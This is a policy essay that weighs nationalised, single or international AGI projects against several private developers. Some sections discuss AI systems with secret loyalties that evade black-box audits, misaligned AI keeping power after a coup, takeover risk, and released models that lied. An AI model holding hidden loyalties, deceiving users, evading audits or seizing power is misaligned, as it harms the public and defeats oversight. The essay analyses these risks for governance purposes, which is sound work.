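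Some executives who would lose their companies to nationalisation take the idea seriously. Futurism reported that during the Pentagon dispute, Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though it didn't seem likely on the current path. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he also called a close partnership between governments and developers very important. His remark about a government project is evidence that not every developer thinks private control is best, but it didn't commit OpenAI to anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to the military, said in June that momentum was with those who want to nationalise the industry, which he meant as a warning to his fellow executives.

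### Would politicians run it badly?

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that state control would replace a process of discovery with political choice. Competing companies try different designs, and customers and investors find out which ones work. In a government project, officials would decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to fund and which uses to allow. Thierer fears this would harm both innovation and free speech. He would rather address AI's dangers through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

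A government can fund several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project tried different ways of enriching uranium while also making plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. The Special Competitive Studies Project also wants several AGI programmes to run in parallel. But officials would still choose which approaches to fund, and researchers with an unfashionable idea would have one possible funder instead of dozens.

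Thierer's worry about political control is harder to answer. Judge Lin found that officials had tried to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. Supporters of a government project can point out that private ownership didn't prevent this. But Anthropic could at least refuse and sue, whereas officials who owned Claude could have lifted the ban on surveillance with an internal instruction.

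The danger varies among the four arrangements more than Thierer acknowledges. He condemns equity stakes and full ownership together because both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to the market. But officials have little control over what a model will do if the government is only a passive shareholder, and nearly complete control if it runs the laboratory.

### Would a bid for monopoly invite sabotage?

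*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against an AGI Manhattan Project because rival countries would have reason to stop it. If one country seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would expect either to live at its mercy or to suffer with everyone else when it lost control of the system. They could spy on the project, then corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. A government project intended to reach superintelligence first would alert rivals early, and satellites could see the buildings and power stations it needed.

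American strategists have considered doing the same to others. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt chairs, recommended its Manhattan-style programmes in a January 2025 memo, two months before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. The memo also asked the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay AGI systems" that an adversary had turned against the United States. China could hardly be expected to rule out similar options while the US government was being advised to prepare them.

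Sabotage would weaken Aschenbrenner's safety argument in particular. Suppose a project is a year ahead and plans to spend six months of its lead on safety. An attack that sets it back eight months leaves a lead of only four months, and the safety work is the easiest thing to cut. In the 2013 race model with enmity at its maximum, reducing the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 80%.

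Supporters of a government project can fairly reply that the incentive to attack comes from the lead, not from who owns it. China would have as much to fear from an OpenAI on the verge of superintelligence as from a government project, particularly if Washington could commandeer the company under the Defense Production Act. A government might also deter attacks better, because states often get away with hacking companies, whereas an attack on a military laboratory looks like an act of war. That could make rivals more cautious, or make any attack that did happen much more dangerous.

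Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's objection applies to any attempt at a monopoly, public or private, but announcing a national race makes such an attempt harder to deny. A government would give its rivals less reason to attack if it presented its project as a way to match them and was willing to accept inspections. The Commission gave rivals more reason to attack when it recommended "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

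### How good is the Manhattan Project comparison?

The Manhattan Project was much better at keeping secrets from Americans than from the Soviet Union. Physicists at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. An AGI project would start with less secrecy because its researchers would come from companies that have sold and described their models for years. Stolen model weights would also be more useful than a stolen bomb design, because the thief wouldn't need to build a plutonium factory to use them.

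Most members of Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for. The army hid the spending in larger budgets, and in 1944 officials briefed a few congressional leaders so that the funds would continue without debate. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, had come across one of the project's sites, but he agreed not to investigate it when the secretary of war asked him to. An AGI project kept secret from most of Congress in this way would remove the main check on the president. Officials couldn't easily hide its data centres, but they could still classify the work inside them.

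Money would be a bigger obstacle now than it was for the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic's cloud contracts alone will cost more than that in an average year. The US government could afford a project on that scale, but it would have to ask Congress for sums too large to hide, which would at least make the project easier to oversee.

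The bomb depended on private expertise too. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, for a fee of one dollar above its costs, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran a uranium plant. These companies had no bomb business to protect, whereas AI developers have customers, investors and competing products, and many of their staff hold valuable shares. The government could requisition some of their computers, but it couldn't make the researchers stay, some of whom chose their employer because it restricted military uses.

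The largest difference between an AGI project and the Manhattan Project is that an AGI project has no known end point. The Manhattan Project had to produce a working atomic bomb, and it tested one in July 1945. People disagree about what would count as AGI, and a project that reached it could go straight on to superintelligence. Even with a clear goal, the Manhattan Project wasn't easy to stop. Its original purpose was to get the bomb before Nazi Germany, but when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, almost everyone except the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned, kept working on it.

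Leader proposes combining the Manhattan Project's focus with the public engagement of the Apollo programme and the openness of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. The combination is appealing, but a project can't run as an open research network and also keep its methods from rivals. It can still be open about its goals, budget and safety rules while keeping its model weights secret.

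### Safeguards inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks what would make such a project safer. Drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven safeguards. Each has a fairly simple weakness if the project's leaders, or the president above them, don't want to be restrained:

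| Safeguard | What it would involve | How unwilling leaders could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, after set increases in compute and when models show listed abilities; protected channels for dissent | Ignore the reports or punish the people who make them |
| Pause protocols | Work stops at set risk thresholds; staff as well as leaders can trigger an emergency pause | Raise the thresholds |
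| Board oversight | Technical experts approve new training runs and wider permissions for models | Appoint loyal members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors, plus a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint | Withhold information or disregard the estimate |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals and plans for crises, including theft and power grabs from within | Leave the plans unused |
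| Verification project | Develops ways to check compliance with international limits on AI | Cut its budget |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI systems may do in the project's own research | Have a compliant board relax the limits |

Some of these measures would be useful even if the leaders meant well. Dangerous abilities may appear without warning, and the technical staff will see them first. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up to carry urgent warnings to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one. She would also give anonymous dissenters a representative to argue their case, and require someone to resolve the complaint.

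The Manhattan Project shows why resolving this question matters. In July 1945, about 70 of its scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. They sent it through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until it was too late, and Truman never saw it.

The board and the whistleblower protections are the only safeguards on the list that could bind an unwilling president, because Congress could write both into law. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to have the legal power to block training runs. That power would be weak if the president could dismiss board members at will, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to remove the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. Whistleblowers would need to be able to report to people with security clearances, such as members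 of a congressional committee like those that oversee the intelligence agencies.

Such a committee would matter more than most of the seven safeguards, because Congress can refuse money to a project it no longer trusts. The Manhattan Project had no such check. The other safeguards would help leaders who wanted to be careful, but they depend largely on goodwill, and those leaders could be gone after the next election.

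### How China directs its developers

China has no single government project to build AGI either. The Special Competitive Studies Project identifies two state-backed institutes that openly aim to build it, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But China's best-known models come from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which compete with one another for users and staff.

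The state influences those companies by supplying some of what they need. *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND study, describes Chinese support at every level of the industry, from chips and data centres to laboratories and applications. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) to invest. That is less than SpaceX's AI business spent on capital in a year, so the companies still depend heavily on their own money.

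Beijing also controls what they release. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who pay close attention to political content. The rules don't cover models that companies develop and use only internally, and European law has a similar gap. The state has a more direct role in some companies. For example, a state-backed investor holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appoints one of its three directors.

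China subsidises and closely watches a group of companies, which is close to soft nationalisation. This weakens the Commission's case for a Manhattan Project. The United States might need to match China if it were pouring its resources into one secret programme. With China's current approach, an American crash programme might instead start a contest between the two governments. China could still centralise quickly, because its companies have so little protection from the government.

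In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they halted the record share sale of Ant Group, his payments company, and no court examined whether they were punishing him for what he said. Anthropic got two courts to consider whether it was being punished for what it said, and won in one of them.

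## Is one AGI project safer than several?

A government that takes charge of AGI can support several developers or replace them with a single centralised project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good because it would hold too much power.

The version of *Should there be just one western AGI project* posted on the forum LessWrong defines centralising as merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Only one organisation would then do pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data before developers adapt it for particular uses. The paper uses "Western" to mean mostly American, because it assumes that AGI will arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to matter.

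### Rivalry between American companies

In the 2013 race model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut back on safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a global project but warns that such a project could become much more powerful than any one member state.

Forethought expects a smaller benefit from merging American companies. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition could also improve safety by leading companies to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research and win customers with safer products.

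That last hope looked weaker after several companies released models that blatantly lied. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion admitted switching to such models anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, and other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

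Two projects might be a reasonable compromise. Fewer teams usually meant less risk in the 2013 model, but with a second project, someone outside the first would understand the technology.

### Could speeding up reduce the race with China?

One argument for merging American projects is that pooling their compute might speed up American development, and a faster start could let the United States go more slowly later, when AI becomes dangerous.

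Suppose the United States would otherwise reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If pooling compute in one project cut the American time to 20 months, the lead would grow from six months to ten, and the project could pause for nine months and still finish first. But if China responded by cutting its own time to 25 months, and bureaucracy delayed the Americans by two months, the lead would shrink to three months.

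Forethought identifies several effects that could cancel the benefit:

- China might centralise its own development, perhaps more efficiently than the United States.
- A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative.
- China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.
- A project whose founders promised to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a long lead.
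- China might try harder to steal the model, although better security would make theft more difficult.

The argument also assumes that both governments judge the lead correctly. An American government that wrongly believed China was close behind would keep racing.

Pooling compute in one project may not lengthen the United States' lead over China much. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This comparison doesn't show what a merged project could do, because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Companies can also share compute without merging. For example, Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to Zvi's *AI #167*.

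The United States could try to lengthen its lead in other ways. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, favors extending that lead to buy time for managing risks, while avoiding rules that concentrate power in a few companies.

Nobody knows how China would respond to a merger. It has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). A merger wouldn't directly constrain Chinese developers, but Beijing might well see it as part of an attempt to do so.

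### How a single project gains power

Merging the projects would give one organisation more money, compute and researchers than any company has now. It would also remove the rivals that have the expertise to recognise misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it.

Outsiders would probably also have less access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models quickly and cheaply, whereas a monopoly could keep its best model for itself. If that model gave its users a large economic or political advantage, everyone else would fall behind.

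A commenter on LessWrong objected that a monopoly would have a strong reason to sell its models, because it could charge far more than its running costs. As the only employer in its field, it might also pay researchers less, and the extra profit could speed up development. The reply was that the project could sell a weaker model at a high price and use its best one to protect its monopoly.

Forethought also expects a single project to have closer ties with the government, because the president's staff can work more closely with one developer than with five. Those ties would give the project access to state resources and make it harder for the project and the government to check each other.

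The government can restrict access even when there are several developers. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in June 2026 that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6. Having several companies therefore doesn't guarantee wide access, but officials have to deal with more than one organisation that can object.

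Legislators could try to write similar protections into a single project's rules by requiring it to publish its risk assessments, stay out of political lobbying and let other companies sell its models. Forethought objects that the project would follow these rules because policy required it, while a company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive. A very powerful project might ignore the rules or persuade the government to repeal them.

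### Coups and secret loyalties

Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle if they obeyed the person seeking power.

A developer might also give its AI systems secret loyalties, which are hidden biases towards the interests of the developer or a small group. Such a system could give government officials subtly slanted advice, or behave normally until the developer or group needed it. If many agencies used the same system, its secret loyalty would affect them all.

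Forethought thinks a single project would increase the danger of a coup because its leaders could more easily keep the best systems to themselves. Fewer independent experts would be able to discover a secret loyalty built into those systems, and fewer other centres of power could resist a coup. But Hadshar and Davidson note that fierce competition between projects might give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

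Rivals may not be very good at finding secret loyalties in each other's models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models whose narrow loyalties could escape audits that examined them only from the outside. Rivals usually have only that kind of access. They would be more useful if a regulator let their experts, or former employees, inspect a model and its training records directly.

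A coup could also end with an AI system in charge. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems were misaligned, they might keep the power for themselves. Preventing coups therefore also reduces the danger from misaligned AI.

### Are the weights safer in one place?

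AI companies could improve their security considerably. In December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe*, citing the Financial Times, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. At level three, a company can withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to spying by technically advanced states. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

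A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and better access to government expertise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a national project may be the most secure kind, because it can impose strict standards on staff, buildings and computers. It also warns that leaders could misuse such a project to undermine democracy.

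Another commenter on LessWrong explained why several projects could be easier to steal from. Suppose a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing one project's model. With three equally capable projects, the hacker needs to succeed only once. Even if splitting the effort lowered the chance to 33% for each project, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The chance for each project would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as safe as one.

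The commenter made up the percentages and assumed that the attempts were independent. A single project could also be more vulnerable than the example suggests. If three companies with 100 employees each became a national project with 1,000, spies would have over three times as many people to recruit.

China would probably try harder to steal from a national project, and might start earlier, before the project's security was ready. One critic replied that a model's value to a thief depends on what it can do, so an equally capable model should attract the same effort whoever owns it. But if the US government put all its resources into AGI, China might conclude that AGI was decisive, or that the United States wanted to dominate China.

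Forethought concludes that merging projects might do more to protect model weights from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which has the skill and motivation to keep trying to steal them. Whether several projects would be secure enough also matters more than whether one would be slightly more secure. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of several projects expected that the US government could provide level four security, and perhaps level five, to between two and five projects.

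That would be a large improvement on the December ratings, and companies may not make it voluntarily. Tighter controls on access could slow their research, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A government could remove that reason by requiring all of them to meet the same standard, but it would need to inspect the results.

Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, other developers could copy its abilities by training a new model on its answers, a process called distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend (2026) reports the same warning in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. A single project could make distillation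 harder by selling less access, but the public would then have worse AI too.

### The tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought lean against centralising AGI development, though they are much more confident that the answer is unclear than that centralising is bad. They expect it to greatly increase the concentration of power and do little to reduce the risk of AI taking over. They think regulation could control much of the rivalry between American companies, while merging them would probably intensify the race with China.

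They also put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. A reader with a higher estimate could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose merging reduced the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by four percentage points. If the takeover risk began at 10%, merging would remove two points of it and would be worthwhile only if a takeover were more than twice as bad as a dictatorship. If the risk began at 50%, merging would remove ten points and would be worthwhile even if the two outcomes were equally bad.

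The calculation holds only if merging the projects makes a takeover less likely. If merging made a takeover more likely, for example by worsening the race with China, a higher estimate of the danger would strengthen the case against it.

Forethought's later note *AGI and World Government* leans towards a government-led project, but it assumes that one project will pull far ahead anyway. Hadshar and Davidson don't think this is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but two can still make a profit if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. If training cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two equal projects would each receive $125 billion in revenue and cover their costs, while three would each lose money.

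The leading AI projects have stayed close in capability so far. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. A government that wanted to keep only the leading project would have trouble identifying it.

An intelligence explosion could still give one developer an overwhelming lead. To prevent that, a government could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best, a measure that includes improvements in algorithms. Selling weights would limit the leader's advantage but give thieves more places to steal them from.

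### More chances of disaster or more chances of success?

In the most serious objection on LessWrong, a commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system, five projects have about a 23% chance of building at least one. The commenter thinks attacking is easier than defending, so one bad system could cause a catastrophe even if several good ones already existed.

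Davidson replied that one good project might save the others by finding a reliable way to align AI, or by showing convincingly that the usual training methods produce dangerous systems. If each project had an independent 40% chance of finding a solution, having five projects instead of one would raise the chance that at least one succeeded from 40% to 92%. The critic doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets with their competitors.

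Both calculations assume that the projects are independent, but AI developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. If the projects all shared a flaw, adding more of them would create less extra risk than the urn suggests, and less protection too.

Davidson thought the benefits of having several projects would far outweigh the drawbacks for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world. Having fewer projects may therefore make sense at the most dangerous stage, although a government would have to recognise that stage in time and act quickly.

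### Would a merger slow progress, and would that help?

John Wentworth, a researcher who took part in the discussion, thought a merger would slow progress greatly. He rejected the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, because almost nobody in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it. He preferred the example of fusion energy, where many research groups were learning quickly in the 1960s. Supporters of one expensive design, the tokamak, then won most of the government money, and progress became very slow.

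Another commenter said the materials and electronics of the time were too primitive for fusion to work. In that case, the difficulty may have led to centralisation, rather than the other way round. But a third participant estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use designs other than the tokamak, including some from the 1960s, so the field may have abandoned promising ideas too early.

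People who want more time for safety work might welcome a slower project. One of the original authors thought this was reasonable but didn't want to gain time through bureaucratic incompetence, which would slow safety work too. A deliberate pause would be more useful, and a government could arrange one more easily with a single developer because it would have fewer people to convince.

A single project would also depend more on the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless centralised project could damage national security more than the current arrangement does. With several companies, one bad leader controls only part of the field, though under the urn argument even that may be enough for a disaster.

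### One developer and many sellers

A proposal in the LessWrong discussion is meant to combine the advantages of having one project and having several. A single "Pre-Training Project" would train the most powerful models and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project couldn't sell to the public, lobby politicians or try to influence public opinion.

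This would end the domestic race to train larger models while giving customers a choice of suppliers. But the project would have the best model before anyone else. Under the proposal, it could also build AI agents for research, which could help start an intelligence explosion inside an organisation that nobody else could match. The companies would depend on the project for their main product, so they might hesitate to criticise it.

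Another weakness is that pre-training is no longer the only stage that needs a lot of compute or creates serious danger. The training that OpenAI paused in August 2026 was reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The private companies could continue the race through reinforcement learning if it were unlimited, so a limit would have to cover all the compute that goes into a model.

The companies would need access to the weights to look properly for secret loyalties. If each company had its own copy, it could inspect the weights independently, but thieves would have at least six targets instead of one. If the project kept the weights on its own computers, they would be harder to steal, but the companies would see only what the project allowed.

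Forethought also suggests keeping several developers but requiring them to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. One commenter thought regulation that strict would amount to centralisation. Davidson disagreed, because the central body wouldn't have sole control of the technology.

An approval body would need a way to measure progress during training. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed one in November 2026 based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and called on other developers to publish their figures. This measure would cover pre-training but could miss abilities a model gains later.

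*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether an American national project should be one large effort or several separate ones. Starting with separate developers under central approval would keep both options available, because a government could merge them later if approval failed but would struggle to recreate independent rivals after a merger.

The choice between one project and several depends on these beliefs:

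| Risk | Belief that favours one project | Belief that favours several |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between American companies | Regulation can't stop them cutting safety | Rules and customers can make them compete on safety |
| Race with China | A merger would lengthen the American lead, and the project would use it to slow down | China would speed up, or politics would prevent a pause |
| Misaligned AI | One bad system could cause a catastrophe despite the good ones | One successful project could help make the others safe |
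| Theft of model weights | A government can properly protect only one project | A government can protect several, or a merger would provoke much stronger attacks |
| Coups and concentrated power | Laws and oversight can restrain a very powerful project | Only independent rivals can reliably restrain it |
| Progress too fast for safety work | A single project would be slower or easier to pause | A single project would be faster, or would slow safety work too |
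| Reckless leadership | Careful people would run the project and their successors would be careful too | Nobody can guarantee who will run it |

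## Could several states build AGI together?

The leaders of a national AGI project would answer mainly to one government. If several states owned the project together, each could try to stop the others from misusing it. Governments have shared expensive technology before, and most proposals for a joint AGI project borrow from the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite consortium Intelsat.

### CERN and Intelsat

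European states founded CERN in 1954 to pool money and expertise for fundamental research on a scale that no single country could afford, as Chatham House explains. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, where most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Estonia. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

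Those rules would be hard to apply to AGI. A country that paid for half the project probably wouldn't accept one vote among many, and publishing the results could mean giving everyone the model. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that rivals can share a physics laboratory because its work has little military use, which isn't true of frontier AI.

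Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers Intelsat as a closer match, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat began in August 1964 as an American-led group to build a global network of communications satellites. Each country named an organisation to invest in the network, with votes in proportion to its investment. Comsat, a company that Congress had created two years earlier, started with 61% of the votes and managed the system. On important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed Comsat's own by at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could block a decision but not pass one alone. The first satellite was in orbit eight months after Intelsat was founded.

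Intelsat's permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped any member's votes on the board at 40%, however much it had invested. Forethought regards Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. Intelsat also shows that a dominant partner will sometimes give up its majority. But a satellite network is useless without ground stations and customers in other countries, whereas an AGI project might not need its partners once it had succeeded.

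### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

In Brussels, a "CERN for AI" usually means a European institution that would compete with American and Chinese developers. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes that it build trustworthy AI on a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. Their think tank, the International Centre for Future Generations, hopes it could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros (*Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*). The budget is €10–12 billion a year, roughly what SpaceX's AI business alone spent on capital in a year. A European laboratory on that scale might give customers a more careful supplier, but it would also add another competitor to the race.

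Some proposals for a "CERN for AGI" describe an international laboratory that would study AI safety. Demis Hassabis has used the phrase in roughly this sense. The laboratory's members would need less trust in one another than partners in a frontier project would, because a good method for controlling AI is useful even when a rival has it too. The laboratory could also study subjects that companies neglect. But it couldn't make any developer use its findings, and its researchers would need access to the most capable models. If companies refused access, the laboratory would have to train its own models and would start to look like a competitor.

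The most ambitious version is a single project for much of the world. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort. He compares AI developers today to builders who must each put up a whole building alone, because the law or mutual distrust stops them from teaming up. He isn't sure a joint project is the right plan, but thinks it deserves serious consideration. Only this version could end the race, by putting all the power in one organisation.

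The EU's own programmes are much smaller than any of these. The International Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* builds on a call for such an institution from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot network that helps scientists use AI, with €107 million, about a third of one per cent of what Juijn and colleagues asked for. The EU has also chosen 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers, and planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These programmes supply European developers with compute but do not make the EU itself a developer of AGI.

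### The votes in MacAskill's treaty

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published. He expects many of the details to be wrong but wants governments to have a concrete plan in case they suddenly need one.

The treaty has nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip industry, so that China is more likely to join later.

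The organisation would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations. They would also have to let the organisation check that such a model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The treaty reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train large models without permission. These countries would split half of that 10% equally and the other half by population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

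MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing got their shares free and investors bought the rest, the United States would pay about $578 billion of that and the other founders about $167 billion.

Votes follow equity. Suppose every share carries a vote:

- Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes, so the United States can pass them with its own 52%.
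- Major decisions need two-thirds. They include choosing the developer, limiting which values the AI may have, deploying a model and changing the treaty. The United States is 14.7 percentage points short, so it can't pass them alone.
- The United States can block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48%.

The other founders' 15% would be just enough to pass a major decision with American support. If even one founder with an average share of those votes refused, the United States would need votes from non-founders. In MacAskill's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, however many votes it had.

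The treaty text leaves out that requirement, which matters because of a loophole. Companies may buy some of the last 23%, but their shares carry no votes. The treaty also leaves it unclear whether the free shares do. The American share of the votes therefore depends on who else can vote:

| Who buys the last 23% | Free shares | American share of votes | Can it pass a major decision alone under the treaty text? |
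|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Vote | 52% | No |
| Countries | Don't vote | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Vote | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | Don't vote | 77.6% | Yes |

If the free shares vote, companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points for this to happen. But the same problem would exist on the first day, before anyone bought those points, unless the treaty counted unsold shares. The drafters could fix it by restoring the founders' requirement, or by capping American votes as Intelsat's permanent rules did.

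Enforcement is a harder problem because the treaty lists it as a major decision, which the United States could block even if it had broken the rules itself. Permission to train a large model outside the project isn't listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently vote itself that permission.

The problem is worse because the interim rules could stay in force for years after AGI arrived, and by then the United States might have little reason to accept a smaller share.

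### Shutdown keys and divided weights

Besides voting, MacAskill proposes two measures meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it has built AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches.

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows why a promise may not be enough. In 1943 the United States secretly agreed not to use the bomb against anyone without British consent, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to keep cooperating after the war. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of these agreements, banned the government from sharing nuclear secrets.

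The project would also encrypt the model weights and split the key among the founders, using a standard method called secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each state receives a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but two points are enough to draw the line and find the key. With a more complicated curve, any six of nine states can recover the key, while any five learn nothing. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and any four founders could keep them locked.

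Encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use. A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and during training the weights change constantly. A government that controlled the building might be able to copy the weights from the machines.

Special chips could reduce that danger. Belfield describes some that would start a training run only after every party approved it, and others that would slow down or stop unless they kept receiving signed permission. If the American data centres used such chips, troops could seize the buildings without getting a working AGI project. But engineers would have to design these features into future chips, and the partners would need to make sure American chip designers hadn't left their own government a way round them.

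The chips in the United States matter most, because they would leave the country with a large advantage even if the data centres abroad were switched off. If the project's training runs were three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, half of its compute would still support runs 1.5 to five times larger.

The treaty doesn't settle how many founders must agree to use a kill switch. If one government could act alone, it might shut down the project over an unrelated trade dispute. If each founder independently had a 2% chance of doing this in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 17%. If all nine had to agree, the United States could veto its own shutdown. Requiring agreement from three or four of the other eight founders would avoid both extremes.

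### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield wrote his plan in 2024. It combines four institutions, which governments could build up over years or decades:

- National regulators would require developers to report large training runs, and eventually to get approval for them.
- An International AI Agency would set safety standards, inspect projects and spread the benefits of AI. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards and checks that states follow them.
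- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries that don't meet the agency's standards from importing advanced AI chips, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material.
- The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied countries get different levels of access depending on what they pay. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

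He considers giving the partners a vote, by unanimity, one vote per country or financial contribution. He expects Washington to reject all three because they could cause deadlock or let others outvote it. Allies would instead be able to raise objections and, if necessary, leave. Their leaving would hurt the project while it still needed Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips, but much less after it had its chips and had built AGI, which is when MacAskill's keys would matter most.

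| | MacAskill's treaty | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies | The United States, allied democracies and companies |
| Who decides | Members, with votes based on equity | The US government, after consulting the others |
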